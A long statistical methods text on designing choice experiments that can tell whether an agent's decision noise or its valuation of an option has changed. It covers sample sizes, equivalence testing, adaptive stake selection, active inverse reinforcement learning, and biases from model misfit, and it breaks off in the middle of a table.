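For a change in reward, the D-optimal design for estimating both parameters estimates g with a variance of 6.89/β² per choice. Detecting a shift of one log-odds unit, such as a fall in g from 1 to 0.5 when β is 2, takes about 108 choices per period, and detecting a shift of half a unit takes about 430. The later period's variance makes little difference here, because the shift moves one stake away from indifference and the other closer to it.

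Poorly chosen stakes increase the number of choices needed far more than any refinement of the formula would change it. With fees of 0 and 0.5, where the agent starts with log-odds of 2 and 1, detecting a halving of β would take about 1,700 choices per period.

Health researchers use a similar formula for surveys. Bekker-Grob, Donkers and colleagues (2015) wrote a practical guide, *Sample Size Requirements for Discrete-Choice Experiments in Healthcare*, because existing theory did not address the power of hypothesis tests. *Preferences in adolescents and young people's sexual and reproductive health services*, a study in Nigeria, prints their formula. It tests one coefficient in one sample, so it contains a single variance, and it uses the one-sided threshold of 1.64 instead of 1.96. The lower threshold reduces the multiplier from 7.85 to 6.18, but a one-sided test is appropriate only if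 the experimenter cares about changes in one direction. The Nigerian researchers calculated a sample size for each coefficient, could not afford the largest, and settled on 859. An experimenter who wants to diagnose a change likewise has to plan for whichever parameter needs more choices.

A common but much cruder rule of thumb, given in *Discrete choice experiments*, a primer for communication researchers, is that the number of participants should exceed 500 × c / (t × a), where t is the number of questions per person, a is the number of options per question, and c is the product of the numbers of levels of the two largest factors. If the factors are two stakes and two periods, this gives 1,000 choices, or 500 per period. The rule ignores β and the size of the change, so it gives four times as many choices as needed to detect a doubling of β and too few to detect a 25% rise.

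### True causes and declared causes

An analyst whose tests each have 80% power does not necessarily name the right cause 80% of the time. Suppose the analyst runs two tests at the 5% level, one for a change in β that allows g to differ and one for a change in g that allows β to differ. If each test has 80% power and their errors are independent, the verdicts are as follows.

| True cause | Declared: none | Temperature only | Reward only | Both |
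|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Temperature only | 19% | 76% | 1% | 4% |
| Reward only | 19% | 1% | 76% | 4% |
| Both | 4% | 16% | 16% | 64% |

When only one quantity has changed, one test must detect the change and the other must avoid a false alarm. With 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, both happen 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of the time. When both quantities have changed, both tests must detect a change, and the chance falls to 64%. Raising the power of each test to 90% takes about a third more choices and increases these chances to 86% and 81%.

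The columns show how reliable each verdict is. If all four causes are equally common, a verdict of "temperature only" is right 78% of the time, and most of the errors come from agents whose reward also changed. A verdict of "no change" is right 68% of the time.

When nothing has changed, at least one of the two tests gives a false positive in almost 10% of cases. The analyst can limit this by first comparing "no change" with "both" and running the two tests only if that comparison is significant. Allison gives similar advice for comparisons between groups, because testing one coefficient after another makes false positives more likely.

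The table is based on independent errors in β and g, which is approximately correct when stakes are placed symmetrically around indifference. With one-sided stakes, the errors are correlated, and the experimenter has to fill in the table by simulation, as in a parameter-recovery check. *Robust Power and Sample Size Calculations in Quasi-likelihood Models* (2026) generates 10,000 data sets for each condition and counts how often the test rejects. The share of rejections is the false-alarm rate if the simulated effect is zero, and the power otherwise. For planning, 1,000 data sets are enough, because the standard error is then 1.3 percentage points at an estimated power of 80%.

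*Estimating statistical power for structural equation models in developmental cognitive science* defines power for a choice among several models as the rate at which the analysis selects the true one. By that definition, the diagonal entries of the table are the power, and the other entries are different kinds of error. A psychiatrist might consider it more serious to mistake lost interest for erratic choice than the reverse, and could set different thresholds for the two tests.

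### Showing that something stayed the same

An experimenter who concludes "temperature only" has detected a change in β but not in g, possibly because there were too few choices to detect one. Suppose β halves, g stays at 1, and the experimenter has 50 choices per period at fees of 0.23 and 1.77. The 95% interval for the change in g is then the estimate plus or minus about 0.7. Even if the estimate is zero, the interval includes A losing or gaining half its reward.

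Allison's data illustrate the same point. The estimated effect of articles was 0.072 for men and 0.031 lower for women, with a standard error of 0.017 for the difference. The 95% interval for the difference (women minus men) runs from −0.065 to 0.003, so the data are consistent with an effect for women that equals the men's and also with one about a tenth as large.

To support a claim that the reward stayed the same, the researcher needs an equivalence margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter. Evans describes a Bayesian version, the region of practical equivalence, which the researcher defines before the analysis. The researcher treats the parameter as zero if its 95% credible interval lies entirely inside the region, and as different from zero if the interval lies entirely outside. If the interval crosses the region's edge, the result is indeterminate.

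The number of choices needed follows from the same reasoning as before. If the true change is zero and the margin is Δ, the interval must fit between −Δ and Δ. For this to happen 80% of the time, the estimate may overshoot each side only 10% of the time, which replaces 0.84 with 1.28:

N = 10.5 × (V₀ + V₁) / Δ².

For the agent whose β halved, ruling out a change in g of 0.5 or more takes about 270 choices per period at fees of 0.23 and 1.77, and ruling out a change of 0.25 or more takes about 1,070. Detecting the change in temperature takes only 175 at these fees. Most of the choices needed for a confident "temperature only" verdict are therefore needed to measure a reward that did not change, in an agent whose choices have become noisier.

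The purpose of the study should determine the margin. If a 20% loss of reward would alter a patient's treatment, a margin of 50% is too wide, even if it allows a smaller sample. A conclusion of "reward only" also needs a margin for β.

For his comparison, Evans modified the method to always choose the region containing more of the posterior probability, so it never gave an indeterminate result. This makes it easier to score methods against each other. For a diagnosis, the indeterminate result is worth keeping because it means the experimenter needs to collect more choices before naming a cause.

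### Dividing a limited budget

The table shows how many choices per period different designs need for 80% power in the running example. A negative fee is a bonus for choosing A.

| Design | β halves | g halves |
|---|---|---|
| Fees of 0.23 and 1.77 | 175 | 108 |
| Fees of −0.54 and 2.54 | 89 | 369 |
| All four fees equally | 113 | 162 |
| Half on anchors 1.2 units apart, half on A at a fee of 1 | 202 | 179 |

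Using all four fees requires at most 162 choices per period, the lowest maximum in the table. The anchor design is less efficient, but some trials with two unchanged options of different reward may still be worth including because they can show whether the agent's valuation of fees has shifted.

An equal split between periods is usually close to optimal. In theory, the number of choices in each period should be proportional to √V. For a doubling of β at stakes of ±2.40, this puts about 40% of the choices before the change and 60% after it, but requires only about 4% fewer choices than an equal split.

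Often the early choices already exist and the experimenter can't add to them. With N₀ early choices, the number needed later is

N₁ = V₁ / (δ²/7.85 − V₀/N₀).

In the same example, a study with 60 early choices needs about 230 later ones to reach 80% power. With 37 or fewer early choices, the denominator is negative, and no number of later choices is enough. It is therefore worth collecting a large baseline in advance when a future change is plausible.

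These calculations assume that choices are independent once β, g and the stake are fixed. Allison's tests make the same assumption. Choices from one session or one conversation may share a mood, a misunderstanding or a particular wording of the question. Suppose g varies between runs with a standard deviation of s. With R runs of n choices each, the variance of the estimated g is approximately

s²/R + V/(R × n).

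Adding choices to each run shrinks only the second term. The table shows the effect for 200 choices per period at fees of 0.23 and 1.77, with β = 2 and s = 0.2. The last column gives the false-alarm rate for a change in g when the analyst ignores the runs and tests at the 5% level.

| Runs | Choices per run | Equivalent independent choices | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 196 | 5% |
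| 20 | 10 | 162 | 8% |
| 5 | 40 | 104 | 16% |
| 1 | 200 | 35 | 41% |

Many short runs are therefore better than a few long ones, unless starting a run takes a lot of resources. The analysis should also account for variation between runs, either with a parameter in the model or by resampling whole runs to estimate standard errors.

Separate runs provide less information if they are correlated. If half of the variance s² comes from something that all the runs in a period share, such as the same instructions, 20 runs of 10 choices provide only about as much information as 58 independent choices. Varying the instructions can remove the shared part, but adding runs under the same instructions can't. In the extreme case, a language model that always outputs its most likely token gives the same answer to the same prompt, so a hundred repetitions provide no more information than one.

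Group studies involve a similar trade-off between the number of participants and the number of trials each person completes. Courtin, Ehmsen and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Bayesian modeling of interoceptive psychophysics*, varied both numbers in simulated experiments on how people perceive their own heartbeat and breathing. They considered effects on the threshold and the slope separately, since one sample size may not suit both. They caution that long sessions can tire and distract participants, which would reduce the quality of the data. Fatigue is an especially serious problem in a study of choice temperature because it may raise the temperature that the extra trials are meant to measure.

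## How does an adaptive design choose the next stake?

An adaptive design uses the agent's answers so far to choose the stake that would be most informative next. This avoids most of the loss caused by a bad first guess about β and g, though no choice can provide more information than it would at the best fixed stake. The results also depend on which quantity the experimenter targets.

### The loop

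The best fixed stakes depend on β and g, which the experimenter does not know. Adaptive design optimization deals with this by recalculating after every choice:

1. Start with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible combination of β and g.
2. For each stake on offer, calculate how much the next choice would reduce the uncertainty on average.
3. Offer the best stake and record the choice.
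4. Multiply the probability of each combination by the probability it gave to that choice, then rescale the results so that they sum to one.
5. Repeat until the estimates are precise enough.

*Active Inference with People* (Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison, 2026) describes general software for this loop and a trial of it in an online quiz that measured people's knowledge of a topic. Choosing the questions adaptively cut the number needed by 30–40%. To keep up with participants, the software approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution. The paper recommends one that allows correlated parameters when the data identify them only weakly. An approximation that treated β and g as independent would miss the ridge between them. With only two parameters, a grid of 50 values for each has 2,500 combinations, which a computer can update exactly between choices.

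The number of choices an adaptive design can save depends on how wrong the first guess of β was. Suppose β has fallen from 2 to 1 and the experimenter keeps the D-optimal stakes for the old value. The variance of log β is then 7.77/N. An adaptive design would move the stakes outwards as evidence came in, and the variance would approach 2.89/N, so it would need over 60% fewer later choices for the same precision. If the first guess had been right, adapting the stakes would save almost no choices.

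The second period needs its own prior, because reusing the posterior from the first period amounts to assuming that nothing changed. If the standard error of log β in the first period was 0.12, a halving of β would lie almost six standard errors from the centre of that posterior.

### Mutual information

Step 2 needs a measure of uncertainty. The usual one is entropy, which for a choice with probability p is

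H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p).

It equals 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when the choice is certain. The mutual information between the next choice and the unknown parameters is

H(average P(A)) − average H(P(A)),

where both averages run over the possible combinations of β and g, weighted by their current probabilities. *Bayesian Adaptive Estimation with Theoretical Bound* derives this form for two-way responses. The first term is the experimenter's uncertainty about the next choice. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if they knew β and g, because a Boltzmann agent's choices are partly random. The difference is the part of the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the parameters, and it equals the average reduction in uncertainty about them.

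A stake therefore scores well if the possible agents would choose differently at that stake and each would choose fairly predictably. An experimenter who selected stakes only for unpredictable choices would stay at the indifference point, where a choice provides no information about β.

Most adaptive designs are greedy: they plan only one choice ahead. *A Hearing-Model-Based Active-Learning Test for the Determination of Dead Regions* explains that planning further ahead is computationally intractable. Its test also picks each stimulus at random, with probability proportional to its mutual information, instead of always picking the stimulus with the highest value. This is somewhat less efficient but spreads the stimuli out.

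### Temperature or reward?

In the running example, β started at 2 and g at 1, and the agent now picks A 73% of the time at m = 0. Suppose the experimenter thinks it equally likely that this is because β halved or because the reward of A halved. The table shows what one more choice would reveal at different stakes.

| Stake m | Chooses A if β halved | Chooses A if reward halved | Mutual information |
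|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 92% | 98% | 0.01 bits |
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 0 bits |
| −1 | 50% | 27% | 0.04 bits |
| −2 | 27% | 5% | 0.07 bits |
| −4 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.02 bits |

At m = −2, for example, the average probability of choosing A is 15.8%, which has an entropy of 0.630 bits. The two separate probabilities have entropies of 0.840 and 0.275 bits, with an average of 0.558. The difference is 0.072 bits, and no other stake does noticeably better. (The information does not depend on the unit of reward. In units half as large, the initial values would be β = 1 and g = 2, and stakes of −2, −4 and +3 would yield the 0.04, 0.07 and 0.01 bits.)

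The two predictions differ by about 22 percentage points at m = −2 and 23 at m = −1. The larger fee is still better, because an agent whose reward halved would almost never pay it. One choice of A at m = −2 multiplies the odds in favour of "β halved" by 5.7, while one choice of B divides them by only 1.3.

If β halved, the average log-likelihood ratio at this stake grows by 0.27 per choice in favour of that explanation, so it reaches the logarithm of 20 after about 11 choices. If the reward halved, the ratio grows by 0.17 per choice in favour of a reward change and reaches the same threshold after about 18 choices. A likelihood ratio of 20 raises the probability of the favoured explanation from 50% to 95%.

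Individual runs vary a lot around these averages. If the first two choices are both A, the ratio for "β halved" already exceeds 20. Reaching the same ratio for "reward halved" takes at least 12 choices of B in a row, which an agent whose β had halved would produce about 2% of the time.

### Why so few choices are enough

These numbers are far below the 75 or more choices per period needed to detect a halving of β with 80% power. The standards of proof differ slightly, but most of the gap comes from what the experimenter assumes. If the experimenter knew the early β exactly, only the later period would matter, and the 75 choices would fall to about 37. The two-explanation test goes further and assumes that the later state is one of exactly two points, with both parameters specified in each, so it only has to distinguish 27% from 5%.

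That assumption is rarely justified. Suppose both changed, with β falling to 1.5 and g to 0.67. The agent still picks A 73% of the time at m = 0, but at m = −2 it picks A 12% of the time, which lies between the two predictions. The likelihood ratio then wanders, and within a few dozen choices it will usually pass 20 in favor of one explanation or the other, leaving the experimenter 95% confident in a wrong explanation.

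Adding more combinations of β and g to the prior prevents this error, but the design needs many more choices to distinguish them. A two-point comparison is best used to find a promising stake, or when there is independent evidence that only these two states are possible.

### When to stop

Gautheron and colleagues describe two stopping rules. One ends the experiment when the best available question would yield less information than a threshold. The other ends it when the entropy of the posterior falls below a threshold. For a single parameter with a normal posterior, this means stopping once the standard deviation falls below a set value.

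They warn that the first rule can stop too early, because several questions that each reveal little may reveal a lot together. Their rule of thumb for a normal posterior is that information, measured with natural logarithms, roughly equals the proportion by which the next answer shrinks the standard deviation. A threshold of 0.10 therefore means continuing only while each answer shrinks it by at least 10%. In the running example, the best stake in the table yields 0.07 bits, or 0.05 in natural units, so this rule would end the experiment before the first choice. Even in an ordinary estimation problem, where the standard error falls with the square root of the number of choices, it would stop after about five choices.

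The second rule suits a diagnosis better, because the experimenter can set the required precision to match the smallest change that matters. It needs a separate threshold for each parameter, since the estimate of log β may be precise enough long before the estimate of g is.

A Bayesian posterior remains valid when an experiment stops early, provided that the stakes and the decision to stop depend only on the choices already recorded. Early stopping does affect ordinary significance tests. An analyst who repeats a 5% test after every choice and stops at the first significant result will get a false positive far more than 5% of the time. To find the actual false-positive rate, the experimenter has to simulate the whole procedure, including the choice of stakes and the stopping rule.

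### Information about which parameter?

Mutual information always concerns some target, which Valentin and colleagues write as a separate variable in the formula. The target can be the parameters of one model or a label for which of several models is true. Changing the target can completely change which stake is best.

Suppose the experimenter wants to know whether β is 1 or 2, and is also unsure whether g is 0 or 2. All four combinations are equally likely.

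| Stake m | Information about β and g together | About g alone | About β alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.32 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 bits |
| −3.5 | 0.06 bits | 0.03 bits | 0.02 bits |

A design that maximises the total will offer m = −1, where the agent mostly picks A if g is 2 and mostly picks B if g is 0. The agent's choice at that stake gives no information about β, because at either value of β the agent picks A half the time, averaged over g. A design that targets β alone will choose a stake near −3.5 or 1.5, which are equally good.

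In the second design, g is a nuisance parameter, meaning that it affects the choices but the experimenter does not need its value. To calculate the information about β alone, the experimenter averages P(A) over the possible values of g for each β, then applies the same formula to those averages.

In *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026) simulated observers in tests of perception. They compared psi, which seeks information about all the parameters of the psychometric curve, with psi-marginal, which treats every parameter except the threshold as a nuisance. With 120 trials, psi-marginal estimated the threshold 1.6 times as precisely as psi. With 60 trials, it did about as well as psi with 120.

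Ignoring the nuisance parameters entirely would still be a mistake. In the example, the best stake for β yields 0.021 bits while g is uncertain and 0.034 bits once g is known. Using some early trials to estimate g therefore gains more information about β later than it gives up at first. A greedy design that targets β ignores this later gain.

In a diagnosis, β and g are both targets, and quantities such as a fixed bias or a lapse rate are nuisance parameters. Once it is clear during the experiment that β has fallen, the main remaining uncertainty is whether g stayed the same. The experimenter can then make g the target and move the stakes towards indifference.

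### Delay discounting: a test with people

Ahn, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, compared an adaptive design with a conventional staircase method in choices between money now and $800 later. Their model, one of the two simplest that Ballard and colleagues examined, has a discount rate k and an inverse temperature β. The adaptive design varied the immediate amount and the delay to gain as much information as possible about k and β. The staircase method raised or lowered the immediate amount after each choice by a fixed rule.

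The researchers tested 58 students twice, about a month apart, and 35 patients with substance use disorders once. At each visit, participants completed two 42-choice sessions of each method. Another 808 people completed two 20-choice adaptive sessions online. The table shows the agreement between log k estimates from a visit's two sessions of the same method, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Group | Best agreement, adaptive | Best agreement, staircase | Choices to reach 0.9, adaptive | Choices to reach 0.9, staircase |
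|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first visit | 0.96 | 0.90 | 7 | not reached clearly within 42 |
| Students, second visit | 0.98 | 0.95 | 6 | 39 |
| Patients | 0.97 | 0.89 | 11 | 27 |
| Online participants | 0.97 | – | 11 | – |

Among students and patients, the posterior standard deviation of log k was also three to five times smaller with the adaptive design. Agreement between visits a month apart was lower, at around 0.8, perhaps partly because the students had really changed.

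Ahn and colleagues report that the adaptive design measured β much less reliably than the discount rate, and that they have no satisfying explanation. One possible explanation is that the choices carried too little information about β. With 42 choices, even ideal stakes leave log β with a standard error of about 0.23. If log β varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.5, estimates from two such sessions could not correlate much above 0.8. The actual questions were probably less informative than ideal stakes, because the algorithm soon settled on pairs of options that the participant found similarly attractive, and such pairs provide little information about β.

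A reliability of 0.96 for a preference after a few minutes of testing therefore does not guarantee that the same session could detect a change in temperature. The researchers also excluded participants whose estimates were unusually uncertain, because these participants seemed to have chosen very inconsistently. This removed 71 people from the online group, but a study of choice temperature would need to keep them.

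The results are more encouraging about the trade-off between parameters. Across students, the correlation between the estimates of log k and 1/β was at least 0.47 under the staircase but never above 0.25 under the adaptive design. The same students took both tests, so a real link between impatience and noise cannot explain the difference.

Ahn and colleagues also note that the most informative questions are often the hardest, and that with a consistent participant the algorithm soon repeats nearly the same question. To limit frustration, they mixed in some easy questions, which should also help to measure β.

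### When the prior is wrong

An adaptive design uses the prior both to decide which questions to ask and to interpret the choices, so a bad prior could distort the data as well as the analysis. Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2023), in *Knowing what to know*, simulated what happens when the prior does not match the people being tested.

Adaptive designs did well in simulations of parameter estimation. In one set, which measured people's ability from 31 questions, the adaptive design with a wrong prior ended up more accurate than a fixed design with the right one. In a second set, on how quickly people forget, the adaptive design beat the fixed design whenever both used the same prior, but a wrong prior could worsen the estimates more than adapting the design improved them. Estimates usually recovered faster when the prior spread its probability widely over the parameter values than when it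 was narrow.

The result was different when the goal was to choose between models. Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell simulated people who forgot according to either a power law or an exponential curve, and tested which curve the analysis favoured. With wrong priors on the parameters, the evidence at first favoured the wrong curve. The adaptive design made this worse because it chose the delays at which the two models' predictions differed most, and those predictions were based on the wrong priors. A fixed design used more trials that did little to distinguish the models, but some of those trials happened to correct the parameter estimates.

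This warning applies to deciding between "temperature changed" and "reward changed" because that is a choice between models. Each model allows many sizes of change, and the prior on those sizes determines the model's predictions at each stake.

The same problem arises with nuisance parameters. In *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*, Sloman, Bharti and colleagues (2023) use the term "negative interference" for cases where data move the estimate of the target away from the truth. Suppose g is 1 and β has fallen from 2 to 1, but the experimenter is sure that g is 0. At a stake of 1, the agent's log-odds are 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. The experimenter will attribute them to a β of 2 and conclude that the temperature has not changed. More choices at that stake will only make the experimenter more confident in this mistake. Sloman and colleagues prove that in extreme cases no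 finite amount of data is enough to learn the target, and that learning the nuisance parameters is critical to reducing negative interference.

There are several possible remedies:

- Spend the first part of the experiment on all the parameters. Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell cite a study of delayed rewards that devoted three quarters of each 80-trial session to estimating parameters before it tried to tell the models apart.
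- Simulate agents drawn from several different distributions, and check that the design identifies the right cause for all of them under the prior it will actually use.
- Seek information about the model and its parameters together. In the simulations of forgetting, this did not consistently help.

Starting the added-stake design with a wide prior and a block of stakes on both sides of the likely indifference point has little downside, and the experimenter can narrow the target to the parameters of interest afterwards. This also limits the harm if the large gains that Chopin and colleagues found from ignoring nuisance parameters depend on the favourable conditions of their simulations, where the method used the correct family of curves and a uniform prior.

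### Active inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour, often from an expert's demonstrations of a whole task. In the active version, the learner chooses the situation for the expert's next demonstration. This situation corresponds to the stake in an adaptive design.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) applied mutual information to this problem in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated expert moves around a grid with unknown rewards, and the learner picks the starting square. For each candidate square, the algorithm draws possible reward functions from the posterior, simulates the routes a Boltzmann expert would take under each, and estimates how much a route would reveal about the rewards. On two kinds of grid, this method left less uncertainty about the rewards than random starting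 squares or two simpler rules.

One of the simpler rules chose starting squares from which the expert's actions would be hardest to predict. It failed on a grid with a "jail" square that the expert could never leave. All actions there were equally good, so the expert acted at random. The rule therefore chose the jail for every demonstration, which revealed nothing about the rewards. Mutual information avoids this failure by subtracting the randomness that would remain even if the rewards were known.

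Bajgar and colleagues fixed β at 1 and gave the learner that value. In the grid with the jail, the learner also knew some of the rewards, such as −1 for an ordinary path square and 100 for the goal. In principle, the learner could use these known rewards as stakes to estimate β as well, but Bajgar and colleagues did not test this.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environment itself, for example the layout of a maze. A single maze may leave some rewards undetermined, and a different layout can reveal them. Their method has two phases:

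1. In the warm-up, the learner requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn.
2. In the active phase, it estimates the rewards and calculates an information matrix for each environment, which measures how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to small changes in the rewards. It adds up the matrices for the demonstrations so far and requests the environment that would add the most to that total.

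The method starts with a warm-up because the information matrix depends on the unknown rewards, just as the best stakes depend on β and g. Villin and colleagues prove that after a long enough warm-up, the error in the worst environment shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of available environments.

In tests with sets of 100 random mazes, active selection without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The two-phase version, which spent a third of its budget on a warm-up, caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Active selection brought no benefit when all the environments revealed the same things about the rewards.

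The algorithm often picked mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. When such a maze was open, the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were equally rewarding.

Villin and colleagues assume that the learner knows the expert's temperature. They show that assuming the wrong value rescales the inferred rewards, as in Skalse and Abate's proof, and that no number of demonstrations corrects this. To compare two periods, an experimenter would therefore have to add known rewards to some of the environments and treat β as an unknown in the information matrix.

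## What goes wrong when the agent does not fit the model?

The added-stake design assumes that the log-odds of A equal β × (m + g), and that β, g and the worth of one unit of m stay constant within each period. An agent that breaks one of these assumptions can still make choices that fit the formula perfectly but yield a wrong estimate of β or g. An ordinary parameter-recovery check will not reveal the error.

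When the agent does not fit the model, the most common error is to conclude that its temperature has changed. The estimate of β is the slope of log-odds against m, so anything that flattens this line makes the agent look noisier.

### Temperature that depends on the stakes

An agent may take more care when more is at stake, which raises β. It may also judge rewards relative to the amounts on offer, which lowers β per unit of reward as the stakes grow. Either habit misleads an experimenter who multiplies every reward by s to separate a fixed bias b from β × g. The agents in the table have no bias, and their log-odds of choosing A are 1 at ordinary stakes.

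| Agent | Log-odds at doubled stakes | Fitted b | Fitted β × g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant β | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| More careful: β doubles with the stakes | 4 | −2 | 3 |
| Rescales: β halves as the stakes double | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The analyst will wrongly report that the careful agent is biased towards B and that the rescaling agent picks A purely out of habit. Adding a third stake level reveals the first error, because at half the ordinary stakes the careful agent picks A 56% of the time, whereas the fitted line predicts 38%. It doesn't reveal the second, because the rescaling agent has log-odds of 1 at every level, just as an agent with a pure habit would. To tell those two apart, the experimenter can swap the rewards of the two options. An agent that prefers A's reward will then switch to B, while an agent acting out of habit will keep choosing the same label or position.

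Experiments with people suggest that β does not stay constant when payoffs grow. In *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) studied two-player games in which being predictable puts either player at a disadvantage. They tested a model in which players follow the Boltzmann rule and allow for each other's errors. The model predicts that behaviour will change systematically as payoffs grow, but they found little evidence of this. A version that let players differ from one another fitted significantly better.

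Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, found that the preference can change too. They gave people ten choices between a safe lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cares only about the average payout picks the safe lottery four times. The table shows the average number of safe choices in sessions where Holt and Laury multiplied all the prizes.

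| Prizes multiplied by | Low prizes, first time | High prizes, hypothetical | High prizes, real | Low prizes again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 50 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| 90 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 5.5 |

Holt and Laury attributed the shift to a utility function that makes people relatively more risk-averse at high stakes, and they used one noise parameter for every scale. In their choice rule, the log-odds depend on the ratio of the two expected utilities rather than their difference. Doubling both utilities leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the rule already contains a form of rescaling.

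A Boltzmann rule with constant β would predict almost no errors at 90 times the stakes. But in the final low-prize task, 6.6% of people went back to the safe lottery after choosing the risky one, and about 5.5% did so at 50 and 90 times the stakes. The second figure comes from only 37 people, so it is weak evidence that errors persist at high stakes.

When the low prizes came back, people gave almost the same answers as at first, so fatigue or practice probably did not cause the shift. Most sessions still used the same task order, and Holt and Laury later collected new data for *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects: New Data without Order Effects* to remove this problem.

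Some language models become more cautious as the stakes rise, even when the money is hypothetical. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with an even chance of paying half or one and a half times its average. Claude Sonnet 5 would give up 10% of that average for certainty when the average was $10, and 24% when it was $10 million. Three other frontier models also became more cautious, while Llama 4 Maverick and the small Qwen3 8B stayed within 4% of risk-neutral.

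Higher stakes can also make choices less consistent. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) uses a score that equals 1 when all of an agent's choices fit a single set of preferences. For a Qwen model choosing between risks, the score fell from 0.93 at 10 times the original stakes to 0.80 at 1,000 times.

Sometimes an agent's choices depend more on the particular prize amount than on how large it is. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six language models play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two actions match and the other wins if they differ. Multiplying the prizes by ten moved no model's average choice share by more than 4.4 percentage points. But in one version of the game, Gemma 4 chose one action 21% of the time with a base prize of $10, 40% with $100 and 25% with $1,000. An experimenter who compared only $10 with $100 would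 conclude that the log-odds had shrunk by more than two thirds.

The added-stake design has the same weakness. Suppose g is 1, and β is 2 at a fee of 0.23 but 3 at a fee of 1.77, because the agent takes more care over large fees. The log-odds are 1.54 and −2.31, and the fitted line gives β = 2.5 and g = 0.85. If the agent behaves this way in both periods and the fees stay the same, the error in g is the same in both and cancels when they are compared. If the experimenter changes the fees between periods, the errors may differ and not cancel.

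### Rewards judged against the range on offer

Range adaptation is a form of rescaling in which an agent measures each reward against the spread of its recent rewards. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) describes the standard test, in which people first learn about options in fixed pairs and then choose between options from different pairs. They often reject the better option if its original partner was better still. The paper finds that language models also value options relative to their partners.

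In the added-stake design, suppose the agent divides every reward difference by the spread of the fees, and β is 2 when the fees are 0.23 and 1.77. The experimenter then doubles the spread for the second period by setting the fees to −0.54 and 2.54. The log-odds at the two fees are 1.54 and −1.54 in both periods, so the second fit gives β = 1 and g = 1. The verdict will be "temperature only", although only the fees changed.

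Adaptive designs are especially vulnerable to this problem because they change the stakes during the experiment. Experimenters can address it by including the same two fees in a narrow block and a wide one. An agent that does not adapt to the range of fees picks A 82% of the time at a fee of 0.23 and 18% of the time at 1.77, in both blocks. An agent that adapts fully picks A 68% and 32% of the time at those fees in the wide block. With 100 choices at each fee in each block, the experimenter would usually detect this difference.

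### Anchors that change value

Suppose an agent with β = 2 picks anchor X over anchor Y with log-odds of 3, and A over B with log-odds of 2. Later, X loses some of its appeal and the log-odds for X over Y fall to 1.5, while the choices between A and B stay the same. An analyst who assumes the anchors' rewards are fixed will wrongly report that β halved and that A's reward advantage over B doubled, when only the reward of X changed.

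Using several anchors can reveal which one changed in value. The table gives the log-odds of choosing the better anchor in each pair when four anchors are worth 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 units and β = 2.

| Pair | Before | After, if β falls by a quarter | After, if Z loses 0.25 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| W and X | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| X and Y | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Y and Z | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| W and Y | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
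| X and Z | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| W and Z | 3 | 2.25 | 2.5 |

A change in β multiplies the log-odds in every row by the same factor, while a change in Z's reward affects only the rows that contain Z, and by different factors. An experimenter who had used only X and Z would have seen log-odds of 1.5 in either case.

This pattern is clear only with many choices. With 100 choices per pair in each period, the standard error of the change for Y and Z is about 0.3, so a fall of 0.5 could easily be chance. The analyst should fit all six pairs together and test whether letting one anchor move improves the fit.

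Wording alone can change the value of an anchor. Mikaelson and colleagues asked models to choose between sure amounts and a gamble worth ten tokens on average. Kimi K3 valued the gamble at 9.6 tokens when choosing for itself, but at 7.8 when choosing for a person. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 9.1 and 8.0, while GPT-5.6 valued the gamble the same in both cases. An experimenter who uses such a gamble as an anchor has to describe the recipient the same way in both periods.

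### Lapses

If an agent starts to choose at random in 10% of trials, the standard fit will give a lower β. The drop is larger when the choices are easier, because a Boltzmann agent would almost never choose the worse option in those trials. For an agent with a true β of 2 and stakes placed symmetrically around indifference, the estimate is 1.73 at log-odds of ±1.54, 1.62 at ±2.40 and 1.17 at ±4.80.

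The ordinary likelihood gives such errors great weight. If the model assigns a choice the probability p, the penalty for that choice is −ln p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. A bounded alternative uses the penalty

(1 − p^(1−t)) / (1 − t),

where the analyst picks t between 0 and 1. With t = 0.8, the penalty can never exceed 5. For a choice with a probability of 0.0001, it is 4.2 instead of 9.2.

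Simulated choices between sooner and later payments show how much this can help. Researchers simulated 200 agents making 60 choices each, replaced some choices with coin flips, and refitted the model. The table gives the correlations between true and estimated parameter values.

| Choices replaced | β, ordinary likelihood | β, bounded penalty (t = 0.8) | Discount rate, ordinary likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
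| 0% | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
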